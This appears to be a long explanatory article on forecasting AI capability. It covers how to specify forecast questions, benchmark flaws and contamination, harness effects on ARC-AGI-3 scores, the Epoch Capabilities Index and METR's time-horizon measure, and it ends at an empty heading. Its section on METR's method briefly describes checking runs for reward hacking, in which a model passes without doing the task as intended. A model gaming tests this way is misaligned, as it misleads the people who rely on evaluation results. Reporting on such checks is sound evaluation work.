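# Forecasting the Path of AI Capability: Metrics, Discontinuities and Bottlenecks

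## What a forecast of AI capability has to specify

A forecast of AI capability is an estimate of how capable AI systems will be at stated future dates, along with how sure the forecaster is. Officials use such forecasts to set policy, investors to allocate capital, and AI companies to plan research. Forecasters include AI researchers who answer surveys, crowds on public prediction platforms, and research groups that fit curves to test results or model the supply of computing power.

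In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that too few forecasts have come due for anyone to judge how reliable the forecasting methods are. They also find that much of the apparent disagreement between forecasters comes from their predicting different things, although a good deal remains once everyone uses the same definition. Language models drafted most of the review, and the human authors checked it.

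A complete forecast has seven parts:

- The target is what the forecaster wants to know about, such as the ability of the best AI systems to do office work unsupervised.
- A measure turns the target into a number. It may be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a capability index that pools many benchmarks, or a time horizon, the length of task a model can be expected to complete.
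- The baseline trend is the past rate of progress on that measure, extended forward before any adjustment.
- Breaks are departures from the trend. A new training method might lift the measure far above it at one stroke, or change the rate of progress for good.
- Bottlenecks are inputs or conditions whose shortage slows progress even while everything else grows. Chips, electricity and suitable training data are the usual candidates.
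- Accelerators work the other way. The most discussed is AI that speeds up AI research.
- The result is a probability distribution, not a single date. A forecaster might name the year by which the event has a one-in-four chance of having happened, the year for even odds, and the year for three in four.

### How AI systems become more capable

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer feeds the network large amounts of text and other data, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) estimates that frontier models, the most capable at a given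 date, passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP around 2023.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that get more capability out of the same compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from these methods. If a developer uses four times as much compute as a year ago, with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. The network also needs enough data to learn from, and little exists for some skills, such as physical work.

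Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This is cheapest where checking is cheap, as with code that must pass tests. Developers have used it to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so that more computing at the moment of use buys a better answer. The gain can be sudden. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score around the end of 2024 was 2%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took it to 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

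### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Training compute grows by multiplication, so forecasters usually describe it by its doubling time and plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors. The step from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> is as tall as the step from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, so it is easy to extend the trend and to see a change of pace.

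Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. For *g* = 4 that gives 6 months, and for *g* = 5 about 5.2 months. After three years, this small difference in doubling time becomes a factor of almost two between the forecasts, because the slower rate has multiplied compute by 64 and the faster one by 125. The doubling time also gives the time needed for a particular increase. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, or 40 months at six months each.

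### Capability, adoption and effect

Two people who disagree about "AI by 2030" may be talking about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system with a given capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when widely adopted products use it, and when productivity, jobs or security measurably change. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 could both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades to appear. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the delay with electricity is a weak guide to the delay with AI.

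Forecasters can be accurate on one target and far off on another. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. A starting figure that was some months out of date explains only part of the miss.

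The table gives one well-posed question for each target.

| | Capability | Adoption | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise by at least 15 points during 2027? | Will generative AI assist at least 15% of US work hours in 2027? | Will the US labour force participation rate average below 60% in 2030? |
| Date | From 31 December 2026 to 31 December 2027, midnight UTC | Calendar year 2027, with the answer due by 31 December 2028 | Calendar year 2030, with the answer due by 31 March 2031 |
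| Measure and threshold | Highest score on the index, up 15 points or more | Share of all hours worked, 15.0% or more | Annual average for people aged 16 and over, below 60.0% |
| Models that count | Those on sale or free to the public; internal models do not count | Any generative AI tool that workers use, including in-house tools | No restriction |
| Test set-up | Epoch AI's standard method, with both scores read from the table of 31 December 2027 | A survey of a representative sample of workers | The official monthly household survey |
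| Source of resolution | Epoch AI's public ECI table | The St. Louis Fed's study of AI use or, failing that, a substitute chosen by a panel named in advance | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Epoch AI may rescale its Capabilities Index before a question about it resolves. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* lets the resolver adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous if their meaning changes. This is reasonable but leaves room for dispute. Taking the old and new scores from the same table prevents most disputes, because a change of scale then affects both.

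The adoption question adapts one that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* reproduces the LEAP question. Before November 2025, the panel's experts expected AI to assist 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Naming the study matters because surveys that define "use" differently or question managers instead of workers can give very different shares.

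The effect question does not mention AI, and an ageing population also lowers labour force participation. To address this, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff and others for the same economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capability. They told respondents that the scenarios described capability and that adoption might lag. Under rapid progress, the experts expected participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of the fall to AI. Disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast capability would advance. Even a perfect capability forecast would therefore leave much of the economic disagreement unresolved.

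### Rewriting "human-level AI by 2030"

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, recommend a "Clairvoyance Test" of whether someone who could see the future would know for certain if the event had happened. "Human-level AI by 2030" fails this test because "by 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and "human" could mean a typical worker, a very good one or the best alive. The phrase also doesn't specify which tasks the AI must do, at what cost, or whether a model that its developer keeps private would qualify.

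These choices can move a forecast by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, but the dates for even odds were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The wording seems to have changed the answers. Deployment should not account for the gap, because the survey's instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption", although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability.

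Estimates of progress and forecast dates vary with the definition of general AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. On Metaculus in autumn 2026, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027, and for the first "general" AI it was November 2030. The latest median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is 15 April 2030.

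The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A forecast that borrows this definition specifies the standard of human performance, the tasks, the cost and the kind of release. The definition does not specify who will test every occupation, and the Institute instead counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that it exists. Two judges can reach the same answer by counting votes, but the votes show only what the panel believes.

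The median expert gave an 80% chance that this majority would form before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would form by 2050. The overall chance of it forming by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, which is a weaker claim than "experts expect AGI by 2050".

To make the question turn on performance, somebody has to run a test, and the forecaster has to know in advance that they will. The instructions for a question-writing AI agent in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reject a question about global AI investment "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar", because no such report may ever appear. A second rewrite might therefore read:

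> On 31 December 2030 (UTC), of the AI systems that any US business can buy, will any of the five with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) pass at least 90% of a sealed set of 500 tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a professional doing the same work? The set has ten tasks from each of 50 non-physical occupations. For each task, three graders from the occupation compare the system's result with a stored sample from a 90th-percentile professional, without knowing which is which. The system passes if at least two of them rate its result at least as good. It gets the same files, instructions and software as the professional, one attempt at each task, and no human help. An evaluator hired before the question opens reports the answer. If no report appears by 30 June 2031, the question is void.

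Two judges reading the report should now agree on whether the forecast came true. Forecasts specified less carefully can be hard or impossible to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat that needed an arbiter five years later because nobody had defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". In the AI Digest survey, a question on the risk of AI persuasion had no answer after OpenAI dropped that category from its safety framework. Precise wording can fail too. The Rethink Priorities essay also describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

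Specifying a target precisely also tends to make it easier for AI to reach. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), which scored January's predictions in August, noted that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the same effect makes dates on prediction platforms earlier than dates from surveys with broader definitions. The 500-task question leaves out projects that run for months and work that depends on knowing a particular firm, so it could resolve "yes" well before most people would say that AI had reached human level. When a single question is too narrow, Metaculus advises writing several that cover different aspects of the topic.

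### Extending a trend or reasoning from the task

Once the question is settled, Erdil distinguishes two ways to reach a number. The first is to measure how fast AI has improved and extrapolate the trend. The second is to base the forecast on how much computation the human brain uses for the task, how much training data exists, and how many resources it takes to tell good attempts from bad ones.

Erdil criticizes extrapolation for tying forecasters to what AI can already do. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's important abilities, for example, omits question answering, programming and mathematics. Erdil finds the same fault in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu takes the 20% of US tasks (by wages) that language models might affect and assumes that automating 23% of them would be profitable, which leaves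 4.6% of all tasks. A 15% cost saving on those tasks raises their productivity by about 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is roughly 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better language models, but objects that the first step excludes tasks that future systems may learn to do.

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil uses the brain as proof that four resources are enough: about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to run, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, the data a person takes in while growing up, and a good enough learning algorithm. For most tasks, developers lack only the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, which Erdil takes as the upper limit for the search. Erdil estimates that AI research has used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP so far, expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, and assumes that the search is equally likely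 to succeed in each factor of ten up to the limit. A thousandfold increase covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, so the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 16% to 20%. Erdil takes 20% and halves it to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil considers this too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

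The weak point is the upper bound on the compute needed to find the algorithm. If 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP were enough, and researchers had already used 10<sup>30</sup>, the same reasoning would give a 60% chance. Forecasters who use this method have to state such assumptions, but the method does little to show whether they are right.

Results since then suggest where each approach is useful. Extrapolation has worked well over short periods on tasks that models could already partly do. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, the AI Digest forecasters expected the best score to rise from 35% to 62% during 2025, but it reached 82%. Epoch AI attributes the miss partly to forecasters who did not extend the existing trend. Reasoning from the task has been more useful for predicting the order in which abilities arrive. In March 2025 Erdil argued that AI might master scientific reasoning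 relatively early, because evolution has given humans less efficient methods for it than for sight and movement. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, well ahead of the forecaster's January predictions, while no AI had yet organised a 100-guest wedding from start to finish.

A forecaster should start from the trend when looking a year or two ahead at a task that models already do passably. Where models still score near zero, there is no trend worth extending, so it is better to start with an estimate based on what the task requires and put a wide distribution around it.

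## Choosing a measure of progress

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a series of scores that mean the same thing from one year to the next, and few published benchmarks supply one. The measure has to cover several generations of models, because two data points are too few to establish a trend. It should leave the best current models room to improve, and scores from different years should come from comparable test conditions. Developers shouldn't be able to raise the score by training on the questions, or on thousands of similar ones, without making the model better at anything else. The score should also predict something outside the test, such as whether a company can give the model a job without supervising it.

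A single benchmark can rarely measure progress across several generations of models. One hard enough to measure the models of 2028 may give most models of 2026 a score near zero, while one that today's models pass half the time may be useless next year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within months or years of their release, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them.

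### Faulty tests and leaked answers

For about a year and a half, AI developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard test of programming. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 problems, each a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before a human fixed it. It then edits the code, and it solves the problem if the edited code passes a set of hidden tests.

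By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one problem, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

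The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without having seen the answers, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best model was already close to that. The slowdown was therefore weak evidence about programming ability.

Some models had also seen answers during training. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is hard to avoid when the problems come from public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 try to get details of the tasks from three models from different developers. All three reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, its written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, so no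 one can work out the size of either error from the total alone.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others accept incomplete fixes. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. A forecaster should read a sample of both passed and failed tasks before fitting a curve to scores like these.

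### The same model under two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 has much stronger protection against contamination. It consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions, and the player must act to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the test, keeps 110 of the games private and designed them to be unlike the 25 public ones. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation says it believes developers had trained models, intentionally or not, on many puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the earlier tests' code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt had given neither the code nor the name of the test.

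The score for each level is the number of actions a good human player needs, divided by the number the AI takes, then squared. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

Within months, ARC-AGI-3 scores depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers between moves and which tools it can use. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8% on the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on an adapted one that preserves its hidden reasoning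 and compresses long histories. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard set-up as a like-for-like comparison between developers, and treats the adapted one as a test of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapted score is closer to the performance a customer can buy. A forecaster can use either series but shouldn't join them, because the rise from 0.5% in March to 100% in November would reflect both better models and a change of harness. Scores also depend on how long the model reasons. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting.

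A harness built for particular games is an even worse guide. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game with such a harness, but scored 0% on another game with or without it.

Even on the standard set-up, the best score rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months. This is strong evidence of a new ability, but it gives little basis for estimating a steady rate of progress. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so success at them is only indirect evidence about open-ended work.

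### One correct answer or consistent correctness

The definition of success can matter as much as the choice of questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%.

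Small error rates compound. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly gets four in a row right only 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or about 89%, of the time. The leading models are close to the maximum score on the single-try measure, but they range from 80.5% to 92.4% when they must get four in a row right, which makes them easier to tell apart.

The better measure depends on the kind of work being forecast. Consistency matters more for unsupervised office work, because somebody has to find and repair every mistake. For mathematics with automatic proof checking, one success in a hundred tries may be enough.

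Humanity's First Exam is a poor basis for a general trend. It has no history of scores yet, and its makers chose questions on which a frontier model's failure would be surprising, so the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam is largely a test of visual perception for current frontier models.

### Joining tests that no single generation spans

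If each benchmark is useful for only a year or two, a long trend has to combine several. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Applied to AI models, its formula is

P = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Here P is a model's expected score on a benchmark, *θ* is the model's ability, and *b* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope *a* sets how sharply the score rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. With *a* = 1, *θ* = 1.5 and *b* = 1, the formula gives σ(0.5), or about 62%.

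Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test and has never taken the new one. A second model scores 82% on the old test and 38% on the new one. A third has taken only the new test, and scores 62%. Let both slopes be 1 and set the old test's difficulty at 0. Ability minus difficulty equals ln(P / (1 − P)), so the first model has an ability of 0 and the second has 1.5. Since the second model scores 38% on the new test, its ability is 0.5 below that test's difficulty, which must be 2. The third model's ability is 0.5 above the new test's difficulty, at 2.5.

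The first and third models never took the same test, so comparing them depends on the scores of the second, which took both. If the second model had scored 88% on the old test instead of 82%, the estimates for the new test and the third model would both be half a unit higher. When more models take both tests, errors in their scores tend to average out.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues describe the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It estimated every ability, difficulty and slope together by fitting the predicted scores as closely as possible to the real ones. The calculation did not use release dates or training compute, so it did not assume that newer models, or those trained with more compute,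 are better.

The current version covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability. The calculation also gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Its own runs reduce the effect of developers publishing only their best results but can't remove the effect of training models to do well on the tests.

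Epoch AI sets the ECI's units by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Zero has no meaning on this scale, so a model that scores 160 is not "twice as capable" as one that scores 80. How much one point changes a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on that benchmark's slope. On ARC-AGI, the first test in the ARC series, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a shallower slope, it needs about 35. New data can also change the ECI scores of old models.

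In Epoch AI's results up to mid-August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest index score, 162.5, with a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that range covers five to six months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 were less than a point behind, too close to rank the three with any confidence.

Some evidence suggests that the index predicts more than the benchmark scores that go into it. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons, which measure capability by task length, and found that it accounted for 85% of the variation in their logarithm. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%. But time horizons are also test results, so this doesn't establish a link between the index and real work.

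A single number also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides ability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models have passed every group of humans in the comparison, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. The extra detail makes the results less stable, as four of the ten runs settled on a second solution that moves the dates at which AI overtakes humans by months or years.

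### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Test scores can't establish this, because the equal steps come from the choice of a logistic curve of the same shape for every benchmark. If an analyst replaces each ability *θ* with e<sup>*θ*</sup>, does the same to each difficulty, and rewrites the curve to match, every predicted score and the order of the models stay the same, but the distances between the models change.

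Suppose the best model's ability is 0 at the start, 1 after one year and 3 after two years. The table shows the same history on three scales.

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Second year's gain compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* | 0 | 1 | 3 | Twice as large |
| e<sup>*θ*</sup> | 1 | 2.7 | 20.1 | About ten times as large |
| log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *θ*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | The same |

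No benchmark result could show which row is right. Anyone can check a scale of length by laying two one-metre rods end to end beside a two-metre rod, but nobody has found a comparable way to add one ability to another.

Points on the index have a fixed meaning in terms of the odds of answering a test question correctly. Ten ECI points multiply those odds by about eight on ARC-AGI and by a little over two on WeirdML, wherever on the scale the model starts. But a model's usefulness to a company or a laboratory need not rise in equal steps with the odds. For example, when the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so models that progressed steadily on the index progressed exponentially in task length.

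If benchmark designers concentrate on the skills at which the newest models are improving fastest, the index can speed up without an equal change in broader ability. The ECI's growth rose in 2024 from 6 points a year to 14, a factor of 2.3, but another reasonable choice of scale or tests could give a different factor.

### How few results connect the tests

Even a forecaster who accepts a particular scale has little public data to work with. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the data available on 12 August 2026. Of the 62 systems in the sample, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, the research organisation that developed the time-horizon measure. A forecast of time horizon from compute would therefore rest on those seven systems. Most of the closed models had no compute estimate, including every one released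 in 2026, and METR had not measured any of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Replacing a test with a new version can also distort the measured trend. Seven systems had results from both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's test. When one system's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times the other's on the new one, with an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 2.6. A forecaster who joined the new results directly to the old ones could mistake this wider gap for faster progress.

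Costa also compared MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using the six systems with scores on both. On a log-odds scale, differences between models were about the same size on the two tests, with a slope of 0.98. The slope was 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on the logarithm of the score. Whether the new test stretches the differences therefore depends on which scale the analyst chooses, the same problem as in the table above, here with real data. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would require 23 to 31 systems with scores on both tests.

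The results also come from few sources. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results that Costa counted as substantive. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so they may share errors and are not independent confirmations of one another.

Costa selected many of the systems for the comparison with compute, so these percentages describe the sample, not AI testing as a whole. The ECI draws on many more benchmarks but relies on shared models in the same way, and four-fifths of the possible pairs were missing from its original data. Costa points to a better design from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That design combines item response theory with a fixed harness, limits on how much text a model may process, and unpublished questions.

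### What an index can still support

An index can rank models whose scores are well apart and show how many months one model trails another. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026. The best available model had first passed that level in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind, or three to seven months across the 90% range for its score. This lag is the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Estimating how many months a new leader is ahead of trend is harder, because it requires extending the old trend, and the result depends on the scale.

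Forecasters can also predict the index itself, even if nobody can say how much more capable a model 15 points higher would be. For a broad forecast of capability over two or three years, the ECI is a better starting point than any of the single benchmarks above, as long as the forecaster gives its uncertainty and doesn't treat its points as units of economic value.

A forecaster can use this checklist to accept or reject a measure:

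- Count the frontier models that score between 10% and 90%. If they all come from one or two generations, use the measure to detect a new ability and look elsewhere for a trend.
- Estimate the highest score that a model could fairly reach, given the faulty tasks. Reject the measure if the best models are already close to it.
- Keep results from different harnesses, reasoning settings and test versions apart unless enough models have taken both to connect them.
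- Find out whether developers could have trained on the questions or on close copies. Prefer private tasks that differ from the public examples.
- Choose the scoring rule that suits the target: one success in several tries, success on the first try, or success every time.
- Look for a result outside the test that the score predicts, and check how many models and independent sources support the connection.
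- Repeat any claim about speed on a second reasonable scale. If the conclusion changes, forecast a score or a date instead.

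## Measuring capability by task length

METR measures capability in human working time, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure partly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1, which can both be tested on a set of tasks that runs from one second to many hours.

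Length is a sensible stand-in for difficulty if models fail mainly because they lose their way over many steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the paper, argued that this is often so. AI agents (models that act through software tools) seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single step.

### Timing people and running models

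Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of tasks in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. A computer scores every task.

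METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the longer tasks. On HCAST, they worked in the same software environment as the models. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks. The paper draws on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

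A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, slightly below the ordinary average of 2.3. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours. The researchers had no usable human time for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated the length of each.

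Each model then attempts each task several times, with the same instructions and tools as the people. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR later settled on six, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Before the real test, staff try the model on separate practice tasks to choose a suitable harness. After the test, they check that the model had a large enough text allowance.

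They also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Keyword searches, language models and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so the newest models often have no published time horizon.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Longer tasks have lower success rates. In the original data, the correlation between a task's average success rate and the logarithm of its human time was about 0.91 in size. For each model, METR fits the curve

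p = σ(*β*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As in the ECI, *σ* is the logistic function, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it rather than by the models' scores. To keep groups of similar tasks from dominating the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its group's size, so a task in a group of four counts half as much as a task on its own.

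Suppose a model has *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 0.6. Since log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 and log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4, its probability of success on a 16-hour task is p = σ(0.6 × (2 − 4)) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which p = 0.8, which requires the expression inside σ to equal ln 4, or about 1.386. Then log<sub>2</sub> *t* = 2 − 1.386 / 0.6 = −0.31, so *t* is 0.81 hours, or about 48 minutes.

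The 80% horizon here is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical of the models in the paper. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements. One of the paper's main authors later pointed out in a note for METR that a model can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on very long tasks, because this flattens the curve.

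The same formula gives the example model a 99% horizon of just over one minute, but that number is unreliable. The note estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long a model can run unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense has parts that depend on one another, as when each repair to a complex program reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them separately, so solving them all doesn't give a model a long horizon.

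The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that a model can do. The tasks need little background knowledge, so four hours of them is closer to four hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. At those ratios, a four-hour horizon would correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of a maintainer's time.

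Doubling a model's time horizon need not halve the human work that remains, because the model may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Many readers of the chart miss this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

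### From seven months to four

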